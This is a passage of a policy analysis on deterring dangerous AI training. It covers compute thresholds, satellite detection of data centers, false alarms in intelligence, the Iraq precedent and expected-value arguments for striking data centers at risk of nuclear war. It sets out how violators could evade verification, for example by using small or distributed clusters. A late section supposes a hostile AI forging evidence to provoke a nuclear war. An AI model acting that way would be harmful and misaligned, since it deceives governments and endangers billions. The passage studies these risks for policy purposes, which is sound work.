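A tested capability is much closer to what people fear, but the evidence comes late. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, MIRI, 2026) points out that a model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train and only a few to run. The weights of the leading downloadable models take up about a terabyte and fit on a pocket-sized drive. Once a dangerous model exists, its owner cannot prove to other countries that it has deleted every copy. A government that waited for test results might bomb the data center and leave copies of the model intact. It would also have to obtain the model before it could test it.

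MAIM's proponents emphasize automated research as the trigger. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish an intelligence recursion from research in which AI only assists people, but developers are moving gradually from assistance toward full automation. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at market prices, had recently been doubling about every month. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that contributors to OpenAI's Codex software completed very demanding pieces of code on about 8% of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2% a year earlier. Neither trend has a point at which people stop directing the work. A rival would have to know who was making the decisions inside the company, and satellite images can't show that.

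Even if a report that research had become automatic were correct, superintelligence might not be close, and a state might start a war over recursive self-improvement that was about to stall. Another Epoch AI report, from July 2026, argues that a company with millions of virtual researchers could still struggle to divide their work and combine the results.

Developers' intentions are no easier to judge. Political scientist Jason Ross Arnold notes in AI Frontiers that all the major American labs have named AGI or superintelligence as their goal, while leading Chinese labs talk about national leadership in AI by 2030. If public statements were enough to justify a strike, China would already have grounds to attack several American companies. A developer with no wish to dominate anyone can also lose control of an AI.

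That leaves refusal of inspection, which is easy to establish but hard to interpret. Barnett expects some governments to keep inspectors out of military data centers and classified research programs whether or not they involve dangerous AI. A refusal is a good reason to investigate further, but a strike on those grounds would punish a country for secrecy that most armed forces consider normal.

### What a compute threshold means in chips and days

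The time needed for a training run is

days = C / (n × s × u × 86,400)

where C is the compute in FLOP, n is the number of chips, s is each chip's peak speed in operations per second, and u is the share of that speed the run achieves. There are 86,400 seconds in a day.

A chip with a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second, running at 40% of that speed, would do about 3.5 × 10^19 operations a day. A run of 10^24 FLOP, the limit in MIRI's draft treaty, would therefore need about 29,000 chip-days, which is about 29 days on 1,000 chips or 290 days on 100. A run of 10^26 FLOP would need about 2.9 million chip-days, which is nearly eight years on 1,000 chips or 79 years on 100. The largest known run, for the model Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP according to Epoch AI, which would take 100,000 such chips about five months.

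An outside observer would have to guess two of these numbers. An H100 reaches about 10^15 operations per second when it calculates with 16-bit numbers, and about twice that with less precise 8-bit numbers, which some developers now use. Epoch AI assumes in its cost estimates that the main phase of training achieves 15% to 35% of peak speed. At 25% of peak speed with 16-bit numbers, the 1,000 chips would need 46 days to reach 10^24 FLOP. At 50% with 8-bit numbers, they would need 12 days. A spy who knew how many chips a site had and when the run began could still misjudge how long it would take to cross the limit by a factor of about four.

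The spy would first have to find the site. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates how visible clusters of different sizes would be if nobody tried to hide them. The table combines these estimates with the calculation above.

| H100-class chips | Approximate power | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP | What someone could see from above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
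| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | 290 days | 79 years | Nothing unusual: it fits in a 12-meter container |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | 29 days | 8 years | Cooling units like those on a hospital or supermarket |
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | 3 days | 290 days | Cooling towers beside an unusually small building |
| 100,000 | 100 megawatts | 7 hours | 29 days | A large cooling plant that is difficult to conceal |

Satellites become unreliable for detecting data centers below about 10 megawatts. A building for 10,000 chips needs only about 2,000 square meters, and few buildings that small have cooling towers. At 1,000 chips, the operator can do without towers. The researcher Joshua Clymer wrote a program to recognize data centers, and it found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four below that size. This is a single public study, and intelligence agencies may do better. *Mechanisms to Verify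 International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says that even when a building is visible, satellite images are unlikely to show whether it is an AI data center or another kind of data center.

Deliberate hiding makes the search harder. Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out secret sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips. They report that researchers had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to specific companies, and expect about a million to remain unaccounted for after further work. That million is a rough upper limit on the size of a secret cluster, if one exists.

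A lower threshold therefore makes violations harder to detect. If the limit were 10^24 FLOP, a violator could finish a banned run in a month with a cluster that satellites would probably miss. Two of the other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban training only above 10^27 FLOP. A run of that size would take 100,000 chips about 290 days, so it would be much easier to spot. But a limit that high would permit every training run known so far, so it would help only if dangerous models were still some time away.

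### Why a fixed threshold loses its meaning

Better methods keep reducing the compute needed for a given level of ability, but estimates of the pace vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study that put the improvement at roughly two- to sixfold a year. In February 2026, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gave a best guess of tenfold, with an 80% chance that it was between twofold and fiftyfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimated sixtyfold, which would halve the compute needed every two months.

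These estimates have very different consequences for anyone policing a limit. Suppose a dangerous model takes 10^26 FLOP to train today. With a twofold yearly improvement, 10^24 FLOP would be enough after six to seven years. With a tenfold improvement it would be enough after two years, and with a sixtyfold improvement after less than 14 months. At that point, 1,000 chips in an ordinary-looking building could train the model in a month.

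Small clusters may not catch up this quickly. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the measured improvement between 2017 and 2023 to two changes that help more as training runs grow: a new type of network called the transformer, and a better balance between model size and amount of data. In its experiments, the transformer was about 6 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 FLOP, and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If much of the progress depends on scale, a treaty that froze the size of training runs would also slow improvement in methods.

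Epoch AI takes this seriously but notes that the study extrapolated from small experiments to runs about 100,000 times larger. It also credits much of the improvement to better training data, some of which comes from stronger models. A developer can train a small model to imitate a large one, a technique called distillation. In one early case, the small model kept 97% of the large one's performance using about 3% of the compute. A secret project could do this with existing models, even if nobody trained a larger one.

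Training after the main run further weakens the link between training compute and capability. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), most developers used to spend about a hundred times as much compute on the first phase of training as on later ones. New techniques for teaching models to reason then let them get the same performance with roughly a tenth of the first-phase compute. GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, yet it was better at many tasks, including coding. A compute limit set between the two would have banned the weaker model and allowed the stronger one. Epoch AI expected OpenAI to return to larger runs soon, because it had started with very little later training and could not keep multiplying that amount for long.

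Finally, a finished model can often do more if it runs for longer on each problem. Training limits don't count this computation. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the underlying computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Barnett suggests that running models at a dangerous scale might still require large clusters, which inspectors would already be watching under a treaty. Under MAIM there may be no inspectors, and a rival would have to work out for itself whether a data center was answering customers' questions or designing the next AI.

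### Arnold's objection and the reply

Hendrycks and colleagues write that satellites can easily find undeclared data centers, which is broadly true of the very large sites where developers train frontier models today. Arnold objects that MAIM requires governments to observe progress toward superintelligence, which compute, chips and data centers do not reliably measure.

Arnold's main example is R1, which DeepSeek released in January 2025. It needed considerably less money and infrastructure than leading American models, partly because of better algorithms. Officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them, although the United States had been watching Chinese AI closely for years. Arnold wants agencies to also track new algorithms, new model designs and more efficient ways to learn from data. This would give them better evidence, but those advances are in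 private code and researchers' heads, which are much harder to observe than a building.

Arnold raises three further difficulties:

- A lab might make a breakthrough and use it before rivals understood what had happened.
- The United States has at least a dozen labs working on frontier models, some with several sites, and infiltrating Chinese labs is probably harder than infiltrating American ones.
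- Spying can itself provoke a crisis, because the access that lets a state check on a rival also lets it steal the rival's methods.

A state that expected sabotage would also have a reason to spread false information about its progress. Arnold fears that these uncertainties could reinforce each other. If each government thinks the other may attack on suspicion, each has a reason to attack first.

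Hendrycks and Khoja give Arnold the same answer they gave RAND, that the race itself creates these dangers and MAIM would reduce them. They add that if an intelligence recursion proved too late a red line, better transparency would let governments commit to earlier ones.

Hendrycks and Khoja are right that the uncertainty would exist without MAIM. But a government's policy affects what it does when it is wrong. An exaggerated report about a Chinese project might now lead Washington to tighten export controls or spend more on AI. If Washington had also promised to sabotage any project that came too close, the same mistake could lead to an attack. Inspections would help a great deal, but they require cooperation that MAIM was supposed to make unnecessary. According to the original paper, MAIM could bring stability "without lengthy treaty negotiations". Hendrycks and Khoja concede that the more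 stable forms of MAIM include verification.

Stokes warns that the phases of his scenario might blur together. A country would consider a preventive strike when its rival was on the cusp of AGI. But if the emergence of AGI is "neither discrete nor observable", in the words of the CNAS report, officials may disagree about whether that moment has come, even with good intelligence. Tracking the performance of frontier models, which Stokes recommends, would give them a better idea of where China stood, but they would still have to decide what level of performance justified a war.

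Faster progress could make misjudgment either more or less likely. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Sarah Kreps argues that much of the danger comes from the long period of ambiguity before AGI arrives, so reaching it sooner could be more stable. Arnold fears that rapid progress would leave rivals no time to react. These concerns involve different mistakes, because slow progress gives governments more occasions to mistake a harmless project for a dangerous one, while fast progress makes them more likely to miss a dangerous one.

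### False alarms and missed projects

A fairly accurate test for forbidden AI training can still flag mostly harmless sites. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide that draw more than 10 megawatts. Suppose there are 1,000, and two are secretly training a forbidden model. Suppose also that an intelligence agency has a test that correctly flags 90% of the forbidden projects but wrongly flags 5% of the harmless sites. The 90% rate is the target in nuclear inspectors' models for detecting the diversion of a significant amount of material, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025).

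On average, the agency will flag 1.8 dangerous sites and 50 harmless ones. The chance that a flagged site is dangerous is

(0.9 × 2) / (0.9 × 2 + 0.05 × 998) ≈ 3.5%

The agency could require more evidence before acting, such as a satellite image, an electricity record and a human source that all point to the same site. The results below assume that each check is as accurate as the first and independent of the others.

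| Checks a site must fail | Harmless sites flagged | Chance that a flagged site is dangerous | Chance of missing a particular dangerous site |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 50 | 3.5% | 10% |
| Two | 2.5 | 39% | 19% |
| Three | 0.1 | 92% | 27% |

With three checks, an attack would nearly always hit the right target, but there would be a 47% chance of missing at least one of the two dangerous projects. Anyone who believes that a single superintelligence could kill everyone would find that risk intolerable, and might accept many mistaken strikes to reduce it. The countries whose harmless data centers were bombed would disagree, and some of them might have nuclear weapons.

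A failed check is stronger evidence if only a few sites need checking. If just 20 data centers were large enough for the training in question and two of them were dangerous, a site that failed one check would have a 67% chance of being dangerous. This favors MAIM and a high compute threshold over a strict ban that covers small clusters. However, the 5% false-alarm rate may be too low for the largest sites, because the agency would have to judge what the chips were doing rather than just find them.

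The response to an alarm matters at least as much as the accuracy of the test. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes satellite images and public information as especially useful for finding hidden clusters when inspectors can visit the suspicious sites. No government could responsibly bomb 52 sites to stop two projects, but inspectors working under a treaty could manage to visit all 52, and a false alarm would cause the owner some inconvenience.

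### How the checks failed in Iraq

The calculation assumes that checks fail independently, but before the 2003 invasion of Iraq they failed together. In October 2002, American intelligence agencies stated in a joint National Intelligence Estimate that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear program. The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003. Their search team, the Iraq Survey Group, found no stockpiles and concluded in 2004 that Iraq had ended its nuclear program in 1991.

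Some of the evidence concerned equipment with more than one use. Iraq had tried to buy thousands of high-strength aluminum tubes, which the Central Intelligence Agency believed were for centrifuges to enrich uranium. Experts at the Department of Energy thought the tubes were more likely to be for ordinary artillery rockets, and the experts were right. The purpose of AI chips is even harder to judge, because the tubes were a poor fit for centrifuges, while a chip that serves customers can be ideal for training.

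The case that Iraq had biological weapons relied heavily on one Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball, who described mobile laboratories to German intelligence. American analysts had almost no direct access to him. They took reports from other sources as confirmation, but these did not amount to several independent checks, and another American agency had already labeled one of the sources a fabricator. Curveball later admitted that he had lied.

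A presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb concluded in 2005 that US intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their prewar judgments about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. It found that analysts had assumed Iraq still had weapons and had interpreted ambiguous evidence to fit. They made that assumption because inspectors had discovered after the 1991 Gulf War that Iraq's nuclear program was much further along than the agencies had believed, and the agencies were determined not to repeat the mistake.

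Iraq's behavior also misled them. Saddam Hussein had obstructed inspectors for years, partly, according to the Iraq Survey Group, because he wanted Iran to think he might still have the weapons. Outsiders understandably took the obstruction as a sign of guilt. Hendrycks and Khoja make a similar inference when they write that a rival which rejected transparency and fortified its AI project would confirm its hostile intentions. Such a rival might be hostile, but it might also be hiding weakness from a third country or protecting itself from the sabotage it had been threatened with.

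Inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002. On March 7, 2003, the head of the IAEA told the UN Security Council that they had found no sign of a revived nuclear program. The invasion began less than two weeks later. Historians still argue over how much the intelligence mattered to the decision, since American leaders had other reasons for wanting Saddam gone. This is a warning for any policy of striking AI projects, because a government that already wants to hold back a rival may not look very hard for evidence that the rival's data center is harmless.

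### Precise and vague red lines

A government that settles on a trigger must decide how precisely to define it in public. If the red line is precise, developers know how close to it they may go. Suppose a coalition promises to strike any training run above 10^26 FLOP. A developer could train a model just below that limit, wait a year for methods that are three times as efficient, and train another with the same amount of compute. The second model would be about as capable as one trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP a year earlier, even though neither run exceeded the limit.

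Limits on cluster size have a similar weakness. MIRI's draft would allow undeclared clusters of up to 16 H100s. Sixty-three such clusters contain about 1,000 chips, which could in principle pass 10^24 FLOP in a month if they trained one model together over the internet. The run would be illegal, but no single site would look suspicious. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of undeclared clusters, reducing their permitted size, or asking internet providers to look for the data traffic that joint training creates. He admits that a competent adversary might evade the traffic monitoring.

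A coalition could keep lowering its limit, as Yudkowsky proposed. The limit would be precise at any given time, but developers would find it hard to plan around, because a training run allowed one year could get them bombed the next.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that deterrence doesn't need precise lines. They say that the law often relies on vague words such as "reasonable", which still constrain people, and that tax law, which mostly avoids such words, is unusually fragile. Yudkowsky had chosen tax law as his model because people can tell in advance exactly what it requires.

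The legal comparison supports Yudkowsky more. People can follow a standard like "reasonable" because courts have applied it in thousands of cases, and anyone who is unsure can ask a lawyer. No court could tell China what the United States meant by a "bid for dominance", and there are no earlier cases to study. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that "AGI" has too little meaning to serve as a threshold, and they expect regular talks to make vague lines clearer over time. This could work between governments that wanted to avoid a fight. But until the talks made progress, a developer could cross a line without knowing it, and the rival's officials could disagree about whether it had.

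A precise limit does much less harm if exceeding it leads to inspections rather than missile strikes. A coalition could then set the limit low and accept many false alarms, because each would lead only to an inspection. It could reserve force for cases in which several kinds of evidence indicated a violation and the developer had had a chance to explain. But this is impossible when a government keeps inspectors out, and its rivals would then have to judge its training from satellite images, intercepted messages and the refusal itself.

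## Is stopping an AI training run worth risking nuclear war?

A government that can't inspect a rival's data center has to decide whether to bomb it without knowing if the training run inside might be catastrophic. If the rival has nuclear weapons, bombing could start a nuclear war. Yudkowsky thinks governments should sometimes accept that risk to prevent human extinction, because a nuclear war would probably leave survivors who could rebuild.

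The philosopher Derek Parfit made a similar comparison famous in his 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*. He asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought most people see the biggest difference between peace and the first war. Parfit believed the difference between the two wars was bigger, because the surviving 1% could restart civilization and their descendants might live on Earth for a very long time.

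Someone who is sure that a training run is deadly can still oppose a strike on the data center if they think it would fail to stop the run, or would very probably start a war that killed most people alive. A writer for UnHerd, an online magazine, therefore concluded too quickly that bombing a treaty-breaker's data centers is no overreaction for anyone who accepts Yudkowsky and Soares's premise.

### When the gamble pays off on average

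Four quantities matter:

- p is the chance that the training causes extinction if nobody interferes.
- s is the chance that a strike prevents this.
- q is the chance that the strike starts a nuclear war.
- k is the loss from such a war, as a share of the loss from extinction.

Count extinction as a loss of 1. Leaving the training alone then has an expected loss of p. A strike leaves whatever danger it fails to remove, p × (1 − s), and adds q × k for the war. Striking has the better expected outcome only if

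p × s > q × k

so the break-even value of p is q × k / s. (This slightly overstates the cost of striking, because it counts both losses if a war breaks out and extinction follows anyway.)

Suppose s is 50%, q is 10% and k is 50%. The break-even value of p is then 10%. For someone who puts p at 90%, the expected loss is 0.90 from leaving the training alone and 0.50 from striking. For someone who puts p at 2%, the figures are 0.02 and 0.06, so a strike would triple the expected harm. These two people could have the same values and agree completely about the military risks.

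The best-known attack on Yudkowsky's proposal is *Nuclear brinksmanship is not a good AI x-risk strategy* (titotal, 2023). The pseudonymous writer posted it on the Effective Altruism Forum as a reply to the TIME article, a day after the article appeared. The writer granted that the plan might make sense for someone nearly certain of doom, but argued against it from the standpoint of people who put the odds much lower, as most of the forum's members did.

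The case is much weaker for a government that mainly fears coming second, as in the scenario Stokes studied. Here, p is the chance that the rival wins, and k is how bad a nuclear war would be relative to losing the race. If the war would be ten times as bad, even a strike certain to work would make sense only if its chance of starting a nuclear war was less than a tenth of the rival's chance of winning.

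### How likely is extinction?

Published estimates of the danger from AI differ by a factor of several hundred. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) reports a survey of 2,778 AI researchers from October 2023, one of the largest of its kind. It also cites a 2022 study that included superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes a project that brought together 22 people because they disagreed about the danger. The newest figures, from May and June 2026, are in the same institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026).

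| Who gave the estimate | What they estimated | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction, or similarly permanent and severe loss of human power | Median of 5% or 10%, depending on the wording |
| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | Median of 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | Median of 0.38% |
| "Concerned" group of the 22 | Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% |
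| "Skeptical" group of the 22 | Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% |
| AI experts, 2026 | An AI catastrophe that kills over 10% of people by 2100 | Median of 2% if progress is slow, 10% if it is rapid |

Prominent individuals' estimates differ even more. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists 10–20% for Geoffrey Hinton and 20% for Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the technology, and 10–25% for Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic. Hendrycks is above 80%, Yudkowsky above 95%, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy at 99.9%. Many of them gave no time frame, and they did not all mean the same thing by doom. A high estimate does not commit anyone to Yudkowsky's plan; Hendrycks, for example, prefers deterrence to a ban.

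Averages can also mislead. On one version of the 2023 question, the median answer was 5% but the mean was 16.2%, because a minority gave very high figures. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of about 50% among people at a Harvard talk who were asked nearly the same question before it began. People who go to such events are not typical, and they answered more than two years after the researchers did.

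The researcher who led the 2023 survey defends its methods in AI Impacts' *FAQ* but advises readers to treat the numbers as rough estimates and not to act on the exact figures. Respondents who had hardly thought about the subject gave the same median, 5%, as everyone else. This suggests that worried researchers did not distort the result, but it may also mean that many people write "5%" for something they consider unlikely but can't rule out. An article in Lawfare makes a related complaint that the central claim of Yudkowsky and Soares's book is unproven because it depends on three open questions.

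These figures cover everything that AI might do over decades, while p covers only one training run. Suppose that AI has a 10% chance of causing extinction this century and that the danger is spread evenly over 20 large runs. Each run then has about a 0.5% chance of causing extinction. titotal told commenters that any individual cluster had a minuscule chance of causing the apocalypse. But the danger may be concentrated in a few late runs. In that case, p would be tiny for most targets and large for some, and a government would need to be able to tell them apart.

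A supporter of a ban can answer that letting one violator go ahead might end the ban, and every other developer would then resume work. In that case the strike would protect the world from much more than one run. This is a good reason to use a larger p, but only if a ban already exists.

Doubt about the target lowers p further. If, based on the intelligence, there is only a 39% chance that a suspicious site is training a forbidden model, p cannot be higher than 39%, even for someone certain that the model would kill everyone.

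### How many people would a nuclear war kill?

In the largest estimates, most deaths come from famine. Burning cities would send soot into the upper atmosphere, where it would block sunlight for years and ruin harvests. *Nuclear War, Nuclear Winter, and the Food System*, a review of this research, describes cooling that begins within weeks and peaks two to three years after the war.

*Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025) cites one modeling team's estimate that more than 2 billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion after one between the United States and Russia. Three of the team's scenarios show how much the toll depends on the number and size of the weapons. The last column is a share of the 6.7 billion people in the model.

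| Modeled war | Weapons used on cities and industry | Killed directly | Without food after two years | Share of population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan, small | 100, each of 15 kilotons | 27 million | 255 million | 4% |
| India and Pakistan, larger | 250, each of 100 kilotons | 127 million | 2.1 billion | 31% |
| The United States and its allies against Russia | 4,400, each of 100 kilotons | 360 million | 5.3 billion | 80% |

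The famine figures assume that countries stop trading food and keep feeding some of their crops to livestock. In the same model, there would be enough food for everyone even after India and Pakistan used 500 weapons, if people shared all food equally, wasted none of it and ate the crops that now feed animals. Such cooperation is unlikely after a nuclear war, but the result means that billions of these deaths depend on what governments do afterward as well as on the weather.

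Scientists are also still divided over how nuclear war would affect the climate, according to Ross's *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (2025). ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins mention a rival team that predicted less soot and milder effects. Congress requested an independent assessment in 2021, and the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) examined four scenarios, from a single detonation to much larger exchanges.

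The table doesn't include a war between the United States and China over a data center. China has far fewer warheads than Russia, so the toll of such a war might fall somewhere between the second and third rows. North Korea, Yudkowsky's example in 2026, has perhaps 50 weapons, half as many as in the first row. For someone who counts only people alive today, k could therefore range from a few percent to about 80%, depending mostly on which country the coalition bombs.

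### How much do future generations count?

Extinction would also prevent everyone who might have lived later from being born. Let F be the value of the whole human future after the present generation, measured so that everyone alive today counts as 1. Let d be the share of living people whom the war kills, and c the chance that the survivors never recover. Then

k = (d + c × F) / (1 + F)

If future people don't count, F is 0 and k equals d, which is 80% for the largest war in the table. If the future counts a hundred times as much as the present, k for that war falls to about 1.8% when c is 1%, and to about 11% when c is 10%.

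People who give great weight to the future are therefore comparing two chances of losing it, and c matters more to them than the number of dead. No one has data on c. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins think a nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly, but expect it to severely weaken humanity's ability to deal with other threats. Dangerous AI could be one of those threats, if the survivors rebuilt the technology in a poorer and more hostile world.

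If c is 1%, s is 50% and q is 10%, the break-even value of p approaches 0.2% as F grows. If the superforecasters' 0.38% applied to a single training run, it would justify a strike that risked nuclear war, even though these forecasters think AI will almost certainly not kill everyone. Some people would accept this conclusion, while others would take it as a sign that nobody should decide on an airstrike by multiplying small, uncertain probabilities by enormous stakes.

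### Will the strike work, and will it start a war?

The value of s depends mainly on what the rest of the world is doing. It may be high if a ban holds almost everywhere and the target has only one large cluster, but it is close to zero if a dozen companies are running similar projects.

An airstrike would lead to nuclear war only if the target fought back and somebody then used a nuclear weapon, so estimating q takes two steps. Vice treated war as certain if the United States or China bombed the other, and Hu Xijin's reaction to Stokes suggests that many people in Beijing would agree. But nuclear powers have fought each other without using nuclear weapons. India bombed targets inside Pakistan in 2019 and 2025, and both times the fighting stopped within days. If a strike had an 80% chance of starting a war and the war had a 10% chance of turning nuclear, q would be 8%.

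The Indian attacks are a weak guide, however, because India said it was hitting terrorist camps, whose loss would not threaten Pakistan's place in the world. A government that believed its whole future depended on AI would have much more reason to escalate.

titotal expected little from a warning beforehand. The post imagines that Xi Jinping orders the United States to dismantle OpenAI and ban AI research within six months, or China will bomb data centers in Silicon Valley. titotal put the chance that the Americans would comply below 1%, since giving in would invite further demands. China would then have to back down or attack. RobertM, a commenter, objected that a treaty coalition would want only to stop the training and would have no further demands to make. Whether the target's leaders would understand this was, RobertM admitted, a separate question.

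The table shows how much the break-even value of p changes under different assumptions. The values of s and q are illustrative because nobody has measured either.

| Situation | s | q | k | Break-even p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A ban holds elsewhere, moderate risk of war | 50% | 10% | 50% | 10% |
| The same, but other developers carry on | 5% | 10% | 50% | 100% |
| A ban holds elsewhere, target is a hostile superpower | 50% | 30% | 80% | 48% |
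| The same, with the future counted a hundredfold | 50% | 30% | 1.8% | 1.1% |
| A ban holds elsewhere, target has few nuclear weapons | 50% | 10% | 4% | 0.8% |

In the second row, a strike would only just break even even if extinction were otherwise certain, so the case for a strike depends on a ban that already holds elsewhere. The last row suggests that the case for striking a country like North Korea is fairly strong for anyone who thinks a single forbidden run has at least a 1% chance of killing everyone. The case for striking China or the United States is much weaker, unless one cares a great deal about people who do not exist yet.

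### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that a strike either prevents extinction or fails, but many strikes would only delay the work. A year's delay is worth having if researchers use it to make AI safer, or diplomats use it to reach an agreement. If the developer spends the year building a better-protected cluster, the attacker has risked war for little benefit and may have to strike again.

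The risk of nuclear war accumulates with repeated strikes. If each strike has a 5% chance of starting one, ten strikes have about a 40% chance. A ban that lasted for decades could easily require that many, because better methods would let smaller and cheaper clusters train dangerous models.

A strike could also increase the danger from other projects. titotal expected a threatened country to speed up its AI research, sacrifice safety, and put its data centers out of reach. If a strike adds r to the chance of extinction from other projects, it is worthwhile only if p × s exceeds q × k + r. For a person who puts p at 20%, the first row of the table gives a benefit of 0.10 and a harm of 0.05. The advantage would disappear if bombing one country's data center made an AI agreement impossible and so raised that chance by more than five percentage points.

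The formula also compares striking only with doing nothing, but governments have other options. titotal suggested sanctions, cutting off the supply of chips, or cutting a country's internet access. Suppose that such measures had a 20% chance of stopping the training and carried no risk of war. A strike would then add only 30 percentage points to the chance of stopping it, and the break-even value of p in the first row would rise from 10% to about 17%. Another commenter, Daniel_Eth, replied that nobody had proposed bombing first, and that governments would start with polite requests, move on to diplomacy, sanctions and threats, and attack only if all of those failed. This order is sensible, though a large cluster could finish the training long before sanctions had any effect.

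titotal had a further reason to doubt that force would ever be the best choice. A world that feared AI enough to risk nuclear war over it could also spend trillions of dollars on making AI safe, and most people's estimates of p would then be lower. Daniel_Eth thought a few countries might still go ahead while everyone else took the danger seriously. Both could be right, but titotal's argument does show that nobody can take today's estimate of p and apply it to a world with a strict treaty.

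The most unusual objection in the post is that a hostile AI might want a nuclear war. If governments had promised to attack anyone who built a cluster, the AI could provoke an attack by spreading false evidence that Russia had hidden clusters. RobertM answered that an AI capable of this would already have won, and that a nuclear war would also do it a lot of harm. Daniel_Eth doubted that an AI able to outwit all of humanity would need a nuclear war. These are fair replies if the AI is overwhelmingly powerful, but they do not cover a weaker AI, or a human government that forges the same evidence to get a rival bombed.

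titotal did allow for one case in which the policy might work. If an AI trained on a cluster the size of GPT-4's had already killed millions of people, both sides might regard such clusters as worse than nuclear weapons. The target would then be less likely to build one, and perhaps less likely to go to war over losing it.

### Killing people over a forecast

Some objections would stand even if the expected benefits of a strike outweighed its risks. titotal imagines that Uganda builds a cluster to develop an AI that could cure a local disease. Foreign governments with which it has signed no agreement order it to stop and then bomb it. titotal considers this wrong even if the attackers offer compensation. The victims would have broken no rule that applied to them, and the disaster they were supposedly about to cause might never have happened.

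RobertM replied that we don't let people force others to play Russian roulette, however useful their goal, and that the Ugandan scientists would be doing something similar if experts agreed that training such a model had a 10% chance of killing everyone. RobertM also thought it very unlikely that a poor country would innocently build a data center that it knew others would bomb.

The comparison to Russian roulette is a good argument that outsiders may interfere, but a weaker one for a strike that could start a nuclear war. Everyone at a game of Russian roulette can see that there is a bullet in the gun, but people disagree about whether AI training poses any such danger. A bystander who grabs the gun also does not usually put the rest of the town at risk. Someone whose method of stopping the game might kill thousands of neighbors would need to be much surer that there was a bullet.

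Retaliation may kill more people than the strike itself, since the attacker can announce the strike in advance so that the data center's staff can leave. An attacker that strikes knowing retaliation might follow surely shares responsibility for those deaths, even if the strike's defenders blame the government that retaliated.

Another commenter cited Yudkowsky's point that law rests on the threat of force. David Mathers answered that this would justify state violence against any threat, while titotal's objections were about this case. Mathers was right, because a person can support the police and still oppose a particular war.

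Another worry is how such reasoning affects the people who use it. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins report the argument that extinction is a dangerous motivator, because stakes that high could justify preemptive attacks or authoritarian rule. In an Effective Altruism Forum discussion of Yudkowsky's article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, one participant wrote that it was time to take seriously the warnings against doing "crazy-sounding stuff" because of a quick expected value calculation. Someone could use the same calculation to defend bombing a foreign laboratory that studied dangerous viruses.

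A leader who wants to attack a rival for other reasons can always find an adviser with a high estimate of p, and the formula gives that leader no reason to look for a second opinion. This problem remains even though Yudkowsky's supporters can rightly reply that a danger is no less real because people might exploit it, and that refusing to calculate is also a decision with consequences.

### Countries that had no say

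A nuclear war over a data center would also harm countries that took no part in it. In modeled wars between India and Pakistan, the weapons themselves kill at most 164 million people, but up to 2.5 billion run out of food, many of them outside both countries. If the United States and China fought a nuclear war over a training run, people in Brazil or Nigeria could starve.

If the training really might kill everyone, the AI developer is also risking Brazilians' lives without asking them, and for its own profit or power. This gives other countries a grievance against the developer, and perhaps a right to have someone stop it. But it does not mean they have agreed to let whoever volunteers to stop the developer put them at risk of famine.

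A treaty could partly address the lack of consent, because a country that joined would know what its members might do. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, however, only the United States and China sit on the council, and any member may attack without the council's permission. The other members would accept the risk of war in advance without getting a vote on whether an attack goes ahead.

They might prefer a different treaty. UriKatz, another commenter on titotal's post, pointed out that an agreement could rule out ever starting a nuclear war over AI and still be enforced by other means. titotal similarly compared two treaties that are identical except that one provides for bombing data centers in nuclear-armed states. The two would have different effects only if such a state started building clusters and every other measure had failed. Yudkowsky thinks the world would need the clause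 most in that situation, but a country that doubts his estimate of p would see that the clause could get its people killed.

### Acting when equally informed people disagree

The 22 people in the adversarial collaboration included specialists and experienced forecasters, and the two camps' estimates of the risk from AI differed by a factor of more than 150. A president who ordered a strike based on the higher estimate would be risking millions of lives on the assumption that the skeptics were wrong.

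Averaging the two probabilities does not help much, because the result depends on which average is used. The ordinary average of 20% and 0.12% is about 10%. The geometric mean, which many forecasters prefer for combining probabilities of very different sizes, is about 1.5%. With a break-even value of 5%, only the ordinary average would justify a strike.

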